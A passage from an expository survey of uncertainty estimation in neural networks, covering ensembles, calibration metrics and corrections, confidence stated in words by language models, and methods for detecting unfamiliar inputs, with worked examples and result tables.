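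Separate training does not guarantee disagreement either. Osband and colleagues describe an agent that has never received a reward. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, and this agreement looks like certainty. They therefore add a second network with fixed random weights to each member, and train the member so that the sum of the two networks fits the data. The members then agree where there are data and differ elsewhere because their random networks differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues show that this procedure yields exact samples from the posterior.

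Critics of dropout's theory can make similar complaints about ensembles. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) give the example of chemists who predict molecular properties and report the variance across an ensemble as epistemic uncertainty. They write that this variance has no formal guarantee of calibration and that researchers seldom test whether it behaves as a frequentist or a Bayesian measure should. They recommend that researchers state what they are estimating and what would justify the number.

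### The split itself, and the method in 2025 and 2026

All these methods assume that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are separate quantities, which a number of authors now doubt. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that the boundary often depends on the model. The roll of a die is random under a model that ignores the die's exact motion, but a model that tracked every detail of the throw could predict it. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which standard theory treats as random under any model.

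Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, in the Oxford-led *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), argue that researchers use the two words for too many different quantities, which makes their discussions incoherent. They propose starting from the decision to be made and the loss from getting it wrong. They also find that the information-theoretic quantities in the entropy formula can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure. If all of a classifier's passes return 0.5, for instance, the mutual information is zero and the formula attributes all the uncertainty to noise. That is right if the network has seen thousands of tosses of a fair coin, but wrong if it has learned nothing and its masks happen to make no difference. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain why mutual information can still be useful for choosing which data to collect, the purpose for which Houlsby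 and colleagues had used it. The title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also challenges the usual definitions.

Researchers still use and reinterpret Monte Carlo dropout. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) describes each mask as a sample from the approximate posterior, but also as a way to imitate a network trained on a different subset of the data. It calls this imitation imperfect, because switching units off at prediction time does not have the same effect as training on other data. The physics review by Haußmann and colleagues demonstrates several alternatives, including Gaussian processes, ensembles whose members are pushed apart during training, and conformal prediction, which turns a model's outputs into ranges that contain the true answer with a guaranteed frequency under mild assumptions. According to the review, deep ensembles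 and approximate Bayesian networks have no comparable guarantee and depend more on checks against real outcomes.

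## Calibration

Checking an uncertainty estimate against real outcomes usually starts with calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions are right. If a calibrated classifier gives a score of 0.8 to each of 100 photographs, it should label about 80 of them correctly. In symbols,

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence. It makes no difference to the definition where the confidence comes from. It can be the top softmax score of a single network, an average over fifty dropout passes, or a percentage that a language model writes after its answer.

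### Expected calibration error

Few predictions share exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins, such as one for scores between 0.8 and 0.9. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

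Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of predictions in the bin that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Some researchers also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.1 here.

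Calibration errors can cancel out inside a bin. If a classifier scores 50 cats and 50 dogs at 0.9, and is right about all the cats but only 40 of the dogs, its accuracy is 90% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero.

A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without looking at the input. If 10% of the scans at a hospital show a tumour, a program that reports a 10% chance of a tumour for every scan is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor tell which scans show one. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, call this a fundamental limitation of calibration measures and advise researchers to report other scores as well. One is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did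 not.

The program that always reports 10% has a Brier score of 0.09. Suppose another program is given 1,000 scans and reports 82% for 100 of them, of which 82 show a tumour, and 2% for the other 900, of which 18 do. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is about 0.032, and lower is better. It scores better because it separates sick patients from healthy ones, which calibration does not measure.

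### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-label problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues at Cornell University repeated the check on newer, larger networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and found them overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 categories, the old five-layer LeNet had an expected calibration error of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.53%.

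Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider and as they reduced weight decay. They did not claim that these changes were the cause, but their training curves fit the tendency of training to enlarge raw scores, as in the beagle example. Late in training, the loss on new pictures rose while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were getting worse, and a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed it.

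Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores $z$ by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q}=\max_k\,\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With $T=2$, the dog classifier's raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 become 3, 0.5 and 0, and its confidence in "beagle" drops from 0.991 to 0.88. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples kept back from training. Finding it takes a fraction of a second on most hardware.

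Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction, which multiplied the scores by a matrix, raised the error to 25.49% because it overfitted the small held-out set. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration came mostly from scores that were too large by a common factor. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling as a baseline for comparing newer model families, since a general tendency to over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between them.

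### Focal loss at Oxford

Temperature scaling corrects a network's overconfidence after training. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), at Oxford and the driverless-car company FiveAI, worked on preventing it during training in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*. They followed one network through its training and found that the late rise in loss on new pictures came entirely from the pictures it labelled wrongly, because its confidence in those wrong labels was growing. The standard loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the score for the correct label, and it reaches its minimum only if the weights are infinitely large.

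Focal loss, which other researchers had invented for detecting objects in images, multiplies the standard loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes confident:

$$\mathcal{L}_f=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma=3$ and $p=0.9$, the loss is a thousandth of its standard value. Mukhoti and colleagues derive the effect on the updates to the last layer's weights, which the factor scales by

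$$g(p,\gamma)=(1-p)^{\gamma}-\gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

For $\gamma=3$ this is about 1.29 at $p=0.1$ and 0.004 at $p=0.9$. Training therefore changes the weights more than usual on examples the network gets badly wrong and hardly at all on those it already gets right, which removes the pressure to enlarge the weights. They also prove that minimising focal loss implicitly favours higher-entropy predictions. In their preferred version, $\gamma$ is 5 when $p$ is below 0.2 and 3 otherwise.

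The table gives the expected calibration error in per cent, with and without temperature scaling (TS), and the share of wrong labels on test data.

| Data set | Standard loss | Standard + TS | Focal loss | Focal + TS | Wrong labels: standard / focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images, ResNet-50) | 17.52 | 3.42 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 23.30 / 23.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (images) | 15.32 | 5.48 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 49.81 / 49.06 |
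| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 17.92 | 2.39 | 6.92 | 2.19 | 26.68 / 27.98 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (text) | 7.37 | 2.62 | 9.19 | 1.83 | 12.85 / 12.80 |

Focal loss did best on Tiny-ImageNet, where the network needed no correction afterwards. On the sentiment data, it made calibration worse until the researchers applied temperature scaling. The best temperature was 0.7, which means the network had become underconfident. On the newsgroup data, the gain over temperature scaling alone was small, 2.19% against 2.39%, and the network made more mistakes. Focal loss seems a good choice for image classifiers, but a developer still needs held-out data to check whether it has made the network underconfident.

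### Calibration maps at Bristol

Guo and colleagues assessed only the confidence in the top label. Kull, Flach and colleagues, most of them at Tartu and Bristol, distinguish this *confidence calibration* from *classwise calibration*, which requires the stated probability of every label to be right. Full multiclass calibration is stricter still and requires the whole list of probabilities to match the actual proportions of labels.

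They give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. After temperature scaling, one network passed a statistical test of confidence calibration at the 1% level, but its probabilities were still systematically wrong for two categories, in opposite directions. A single temperature raises or lowers confidence for every category at once, so it can't correct both. Such errors could matter a great deal if one category were "pedestrian".

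A calibration map is a function, learned from held-out examples, that turns a classifier's probabilities into better ones. The Bristol researchers had already worked on beta calibration, a family of such maps for two labels. Kull and colleagues extended it to any number of labels with Dirichlet calibration:

$$\hat{\mu}(q)=\mathrm{softmax}(W\ln q+b)$$

where $q$ is the list of the classifier's probabilities, $W$ a table of numbers and $b$ a list of constants. With the same number $1/T$ down the diagonal of $W$ and zeros everywhere else, this is temperature scaling. The other entries let the probability of one label influence another. On a set of photographed house numbers, one entry raised the probability of class 2 whenever the network gave class 8 a high probability, and the network confused the two 26 fewer times. Unlike temperature scaling, therefore, the map can change the predicted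 label.

With 100 labels, $W$ and $b$ together contain 10,100 numbers, and Guo and colleagues had concluded that any correction of that size would overfit. Kull and colleagues penalise large off-diagonal entries in $W$ and large constants in $b$, and report that the richer maps then often beat temperature scaling, even with 100 labels. For the CIFAR-10 network, the improvement was small, with classwise error falling from 0.1857 after temperature scaling to 0.1795 after Dirichlet calibration. However, a statistical test gave strong evidence against classwise calibration after temperature scaling ($p<0.0001$) and much weaker evidence after Dirichlet calibration ($p=0.016$).

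### What happens when the data change

All these corrections rely on held-out examples that resemble the data the system will receive in use. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. The team came from Google and DeepMind and included Balaji Lakshminarayanan, one of the inventors of deep ensembles. They trained classifiers on ordinary images, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertisements, then tested them on altered versions of the same data. For two of the image sets, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths.

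They compared an unmodified network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and variational inference with a bell curve for each weight. They also tried applying dropout and variational inference only to the last layer, which takes less computation. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error across the altered versions. An upper quartile of 0.288 means that the error was above 0.288 for a quarter of those versions.

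| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (1,000 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsened as distortion increased, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling did well under mild distortion but deteriorated sharply as distortion increased. On the advertisement data, its median error was 0.113, compared with 0.097 for the unmodified network. Ensembles held up best overall, and five networks gave most of their advantage. To check whether this advantage came only from size, the researchers doubled the number of filters in single networks, which did not help under medium or strong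 distortion.

The results support Gal's case for averaging over networks, but they give less support to the version that is easiest to run. Restricting dropout to the last layer saves most of the computation, but on CIFAR-10 it gave a median error of 0.136, slightly worse than an unmodified network. The methods also ranked differently on MNIST, the handwritten digits used in the early dropout experiments, than on the other data sets. Variational inference did best on MNIST under strong shifts, but it was hard to get working on larger problems.

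In their hardest test, they trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Even the best method, an ensemble, was right less than 65% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 0.9. In 2026, Haußmann and colleagues still cautioned that most uncertainty quantification methods are calibrated only when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

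### Confidence stated in words

Language models also produce probabilities, but for pieces of text. A model may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each wording gets a low score even though their combined probability is close to 1. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, therefore trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to write a confidence such as "61%" after its answer. Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans were then at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton was at OpenAI.

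They built a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, divided by difficulty, and measured how often GPT-3 answered each kind correctly. That share became the target confidence for every question of that kind. The targets are crude, since an easy question such as 10 × 10 gets a low target if GPT-3 usually fails at two-digit multiplication. After training the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, they tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with many correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 typically got 21% of the training questions right but 65% of the many-answer ones, so it had to become more confident to stay calibrated.

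They compared the stated number with the probability of the answer's text, with the probability that GPT-3 gives to the word "True" after further training, and with the same figure for every question. The table gives the squared error of the confidence, then a calibration error similar to the one defined above. Lower is better for both.

| Source of the confidence | Many correct answers | Multiplication and division |
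|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 22.0 / 16.4 | 15.5 / 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 37.4 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 33.7 / 38.4 | 11.7 / 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 / 31.1 | 15.3 / 8.5 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence carries over reasonably well to both test sets. The first column supports this, but in the second, stated confidence has the highest calibration error of the four and is no better than a constant on squared error. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 12.7 and 10.6 for stated confidence on multiplication and division, which would beat the constant on squared error but not on calibration, so the ordering in the second column is uncertain.

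They also found that 50 worked examples in the prompt brought GPT-3 close to the calibration of the trained version. So few examples are unlikely to teach a model how hard each kind of sum is, so Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented its uncertainty and only had to learn to express it. They value calibration partly as a component of honesty, meaning that a model can communicate what it represents internally and does not misrepresent it. They accept that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share, but think this unlikely if the calibration holds up across diverse questions.

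Ordinary phrases are harder to calibrate than numbers. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) describes training GPT-3 to add expressions such as "I think" when its probability for the answer was low. The model was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it did not. When the researchers trained it to add expressions of certainty instead, its accuracy was 79% with or without them. The arithmetic and hedging results come from a model several generations older than those of 2026, and training has changed a great deal since. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) benchmarks several models on confidence in everyday language. Because words such as "probably" have no fixed percentage, the researchers asked people to annotate 50 versions of the same answer, written by a language model and ranging from high confidence to a refusal to reply.

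### Averages and catastrophic errors

A perfectly calibrated system that makes a million decisions, each with a reported confidence of 99.9%, will still make about a thousand errors. Because the score is the same for every decision, it can't help anyone find them. Calibration also counts a mislabelled holiday photograph and a missed pedestrian equally. Trivedi and Nord make the general point that guarantees based on long-run frequencies apply to the method and not to any particular outcome.

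The errors may also be concentrated. If 5,000 of the million decisions take place in fog and all thousand errors occur there, the system is right only 80% of the time in fog while reporting 99.9% confidence, even though its overall calibration is perfect. A week of bad weather would then produce far more accidents than you would expect from the average error rate.

The usual measures of calibration are insensitive at very high confidence. If the system reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 99% of the time, its expected calibration error is 0.9%, lower than the 1.26% that temperature scaling achieved on CIFAR-100. Yet it makes 10,000 errors in a million predictions instead of the 1,000 its confidence implies. Guo and colleagues recommend the maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, but that is the error of the worst bin, which is still an average over every prediction in the bin.

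Defenders of calibration can reply that nobody has to accept every decision. Guo and colleagues suggest that when confidence is low, a diagnostic system should pass the case to a doctor and a car should rely more on its other sensors. Suppose the scores vary, with 900,000 decisions at 99.99% and 100,000 at 99.09%. If they are calibrated, the system makes 90 errors in the first group and 910 in the second, so average accuracy before review is still 99.9%. Sending the 100,000 doubtful cases to people who judge them correctly removes 91% of the errors while checking 10% of the decisions. This works because the scores separate risky cases from safe ones, and calibration helps the operator set the threshold.

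The threshold can also depend on how much harm an error would cause. If a human check costs £5 and an error costs £1,000, it is worth checking every decision with a confidence below 99.5%. This requires knowing in advance which kinds of decision could be catastrophic, which is often possible, and it makes calibration within each category important. But the threshold rises with the harm, which makes calibration harder to verify. If an error would cost £1 million, the system would need a confidence of 99.9995% to act alone. A tester would have to see about 600,000 cases at that confidence without an error to be 95% sure that the true error rate is that low, and the result would hold only for similar cases.

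Review also doesn't catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. In the example, the 90 remaining errors all have a confidence of 99.99%. In the DNA test, more than a third of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or above were wrong, and a review threshold of 0.9 would have missed all of these errors.

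## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The classifiers in the DNA test were bound to mislabel the 60 unfamiliar classes of bacteria, since none of their ten labels fitted. A program that detected such inputs could leave them unlabelled. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs unlike those in a model's training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

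Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished detecting unfamiliar inputs from predicting errors. On the dog-breed website, a blurred photograph of a spaniel is a familiar kind of input, but the network may well get it wrong. A cat is unfamiliar, and every available label is wrong. A dog in a spacesuit is also unfamiliar, but the network may still name the breed correctly. They left the problem of inputs altered by an attacker to a separate paper. An attacker may change a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice and still change the label from poodle to beagle. A detector that catches cats may miss these pictures, because the attacker can look for changes that also keep the detector's score low.

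### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

A detector gives every input a score and flags those above a threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector catches against the share of familiar ones it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. If three dogs (familiar) score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two cats (unfamiliar) score 0.3 and 0.9, the cat scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

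A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 95%. A threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs then also flags about 25% of the familiar ones. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a million inputs produce 950 correct alarms and about 250,000 false ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and they also report a measure that accounts for the groups' proportions.

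Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline detector treats a low top softmax score as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top score was 91%, but real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC was 90%. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 95%. The baseline did much worse with a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on weblogs. The AUROC was 61%, and the average top score on the weblogs was 93%. They point out that weblogs are hard to detect because they are fairly close to newspaper text.

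### Prior networks at Cambridge

A classifier trained on three dog breeds should sensibly give each breed a probability of one third, both for a dog that looks equally like all three and for a cat, so its softmax scores can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Malinin and Gales, working in Cambridge's engineering department, tried to separate them in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018). They wanted to improve safety by letting a system respond differently to different sources of uncertainty. For instance, an unfamiliar input might call for new training data, while an ambiguous one would not.

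They separate uncertainty about an unfamiliar input from both uncertainty about the weights and noise in the data, and call it distributional uncertainty. Their version of the Bayesian average has a term for each:

$$P(y|x,D)=\iint \underbrace{p(y|\mu)}_{\text{data}}\;\underbrace{p(\mu|x,\omega)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\omega|D)}_{\text{model}}\,d\mu\,d\omega$$

Here $\mu$ is a list of label probabilities, such as a third for each breed. The middle term is the distribution over such lists that a prior network outputs. In their experiments, Malinin and Gales train a single network and drop the last term, so the method needs only one pass through the network.

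They use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each label. The average probability of label $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these numbers, and a larger sum makes the distribution narrower. With three breeds, (100, 1, 1) represents confidence in the first, and (100, 100, 100) represents confidence that the picture is ambiguous. With (1, 1, 1), every list of probabilities is equally plausible, which is the right output for a picture of a cat. The last two cases have the same average probabilities but differ in mutual information, which here measures the spread of $\mu$ rather than of the weights. It is about 0.003 nats for the ambiguous dog and 0.27 for the cat.

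If the network sets $\alpha_c=e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is the raw score for class $c$, the mean of the Dirichlet is the softmax of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes the sum $\alpha_0$ but not the softmax, so standard training leaves the sum arbitrary. Malinin and Gales therefore train the network towards a narrow Dirichlet around the correct label on familiar pictures and towards one with parameters (1, 1, 1) on unfamiliar ones.

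They compared the prior network with an ordinary network and with Monte Carlo dropout, using the top softmax score, entropy and other measures. The table gives each method's best AUROC, in per cent, across these measures.

| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits / Omniglot characters | 98.8 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN house numbers | 90.8 | 90.6 | 98.5 |
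| CIFAR-10 / LSUN scenes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet objects | 88.7 | 89.2 | 94.6 |

Dropout barely improved on the ordinary network. In another test, Malinin and Gales added strong noise to the digits in both training and testing. The AUROC of the ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%, because entropy was now high for familiar digits too. The AUROC of dropout's mutual information fell from 99.3% to 79.1%. The prior network was scored by how spread out its Dirichlet distribution was, and its AUROC fell only from 100% to 99.8%.

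The prior network was no better than the ordinary network at predicting its own errors on CIFAR-10, with a best AUROC of 92.2% against 92.4%, although it did better on the measure that accounts for unequal group sizes. It also misclassified slightly more pictures, 8.5% against 8.0%. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), a follow-up that Malinin and Gales also worked on, notes that a prior network typically predicts less well than an ensemble. It proposes training a single prior network to imitate an ensemble's predictions and their spread.

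The larger difficulty is that training requires unfamiliar examples. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that nobody knows the true range of unfamiliar inputs. They suggest either generating artificial examples at the edge of the familiar data or using another data set. The network then learns to flag the kinds of input its developers chose, but may not flag others. A developer who uses pictures of animals and furniture as the unfamiliar examples for a car's detector has little reason to trust it to flag an overturned lorry.

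Researchers are still working on networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, including those used in evidential deep learning. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that this method's results depend heavily on design choices. They interpret its uncertainty as the distributional uncertainty of Malinin and Gales, and show that it is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha_0$. Since the network produces $\alpha_0$ itself, the uncertainty need not fall to zero as the training set grows. They note that this agrees with recent criticism of such methods as measures of epistemic uncertainty.

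### Distances between features at Oxford

Gal's group at Oxford looked for a method that needed one pass and no unfamiliar examples in training. The later layers of a classifier convert a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer uses them to work out the label. If pictures of the same dog breed have similar features, a picture whose features are far from those of every breed is probably unfamiliar.

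This is the idea behind Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, built on a type of network from the 1990s. Each label $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, a running average of the features of its training examples. The score for the label is

$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\|W_c f(x)-e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

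where $f(x)$ is the list of features, $W_c$ a table of weights for that label, $n$ the length of the centroid and $\sigma$ a scale that the developer sets. With $\sigma=0.1$, an average squared gap of 0.002 gives a score of 0.90, and a gap of 0.05 gives 0.08. The network predicts the label with the highest score. Unlike softmax scores, these need not add up to 1, so a cat can score close to zero for every breed.

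Training gives the network no reason to keep cats away from the centroids. It may discard everything that distinguishes a cat from a Pomeranian, since this never mattered for telling dogs apart. The researchers call this feature collapse, and counter it with a penalty that keeps the scores from changing either too fast or too slowly as the input changes:

$$\lambda\left[\Big\|\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\Big\|^2-1\right]^2$$

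The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how strongly the scores respond to small changes in the picture, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers admit that their explanation for why this works is speculative, since a network could in principle satisfy the penalty and still ignore changes in many directions.

In the experiment with CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.906, and an ensemble of five had 0.933. When the familiar pictures were clothes and the unfamiliar ones handwritten digits, DUQ's AUROC was 0.955 and the ensemble's was 0.861. DUQ made predictions about four times as fast as the ensemble, but because of the penalty it took almost as long to train.

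DUQ was hard to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes how attempts to train it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network at first failed to produce a model of reasonable quality. The researchers blamed the gradient penalty and got DUQ to work after replacing it.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), also from Oxford, keeps the idea of distance but replaces the special output layer with an ordinary softmax classifier. To discourage collapse, the network combines residual connections, which add a layer's input $x$ to its output $g(x)$, with spectral normalisation, which limits how far $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most 0.9, then two inputs a distance $d$ apart are still at least $0.1d$ apart after the addition, so the layer cannot merge them.

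After training, they fit a bell curve to the features of each label, which takes a single pass through the training data. The density of a new input is

$$q(z)=\sum_y q(z|y)\,q(y)$$

where $z$ is its list of features, $q(z|y)$ the bell curve for label $y$ and $q(y)$ the share of training examples with that label. A low density means that the input is unfamiliar and nobody should rely on the softmax scores. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax scores indicates whether the input is ambiguous.

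Softmax entropy can't reliably measure both how ambiguous an input is and how unfamiliar it is. Suppose that two inputs have equal total uncertainty, but the members of an ensemble disagree more about the first. The members' average entropy must then be lower on the first input, so at least one member has lower entropy on the first than on the second. A developer who trained only that network would see less uncertainty about the more unfamiliar input.

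Mukhoti and colleagues tested the separation by giving an active-learning program a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The program reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples when it chose them by feature density. A program that chose by softmax entropy never got above about 50%, because it kept choosing ambiguous digits to be labelled.

For detection they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUROC, in per cent, against three other sets of pictures:

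| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| Feature density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

Feature density did about as well as an ensemble with a fraction of the computation, while DUQ did worse than even the ordinary network. But these comparisons were fairly easy. When the researchers trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that other researchers had collected because they fool classifiers, a ResNet-50's softmax entropy had an AUROC of 50.7%, barely better than chance. Feature density reached 59.4% and an ensemble of three 55.5%. The best result with any network was 63.2%. On a scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves call debatable, an AUROC below 60% is a failure and 60–70% is poor. The abstract of *Deep Deterministic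 Uncertainty* correctly lists ImageNet-O among the tests where the method performs as well as ensembles, but doesn't mention how badly both did.

*probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty-aware machine learning, still covers both Oxford methods. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes single-pass methods as attractive where speed is critical. It also cites evidence that their reliability depends on the network's design and training, and notes that they cannot represent several distinct explanations of the data at once.

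### Generative models that prefer the wrong pictures

Mukhoti and colleagues measure density among a classifier's features. Modelling the pictures themselves seems more direct. A generative model learns a density $p(x)$ over whole inputs, so a developer could reject any picture with a low density before it reaches the classifier. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the proposal at DeepMind in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a generative model that can compute its density exactly, on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it gave to pictures of house numbers from SVHN. They reported density in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel and a lower figure means a higher density.

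| Training data | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures from another data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothes | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The model assigned much higher likelihood to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles it was trained on. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per picture, a density higher by a factor of about $2^{3300}$. A detector that rejected low-density pictures would have rejected the familiar ones first. The same pattern appeared in two other kinds of generative model, and in models trained on faces or on ImageNet. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

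A simpler model makes the effect less strange. The squares of 3,072 independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 typically add up to about 3,072. A point with zero in every dimension has a density $e^{1536}$ times higher than a typical set of draws, but the model will practically never generate anything near it, because that region is so small. An input can therefore have a high density without being typical. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap by the location and variance of the two sets of pictures and the curvature of the model's density. House numbers vary less than photographs of animals, so they are closer to the middle.

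They advise against using these densities to detect unfamiliar inputs until researchers understand them better. Corrections can help, such as one that tries to separate the density of the object from that of the background. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list its AUROC for distinguishing images of clothes from images of digits as 0.994, well above DUQ's 0.955, though generative models take more computation to train.

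### Why a posterior over weights can miss a new kind of input

The Bayesian average detects unfamiliar pictures only indirectly, when the networks that fit the training pictures happen to disagree about a new one. This is because Bayes' theorem, as the Cambridge group applied it, uses only the probability of the labels given the inputs.

Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the training data, both measurements and the noise in the number follow bell curves with variance 1. After $N$ examples, the posterior for the weight on $x_2$ has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. If a new input has $x_2=1{,}000$, about a thousand standard deviations from the training data, uncertainty about this weight adds $1{,}000/\sqrt{N}$ to the uncertainty of the prediction. That is 10 after ten thousand examples but only 0.1 after a hundred million.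 The uncertainty becomes small even though the model has no training data in that region, because more data settle the weights and the formula assumes that the same linear relationship holds everywhere.

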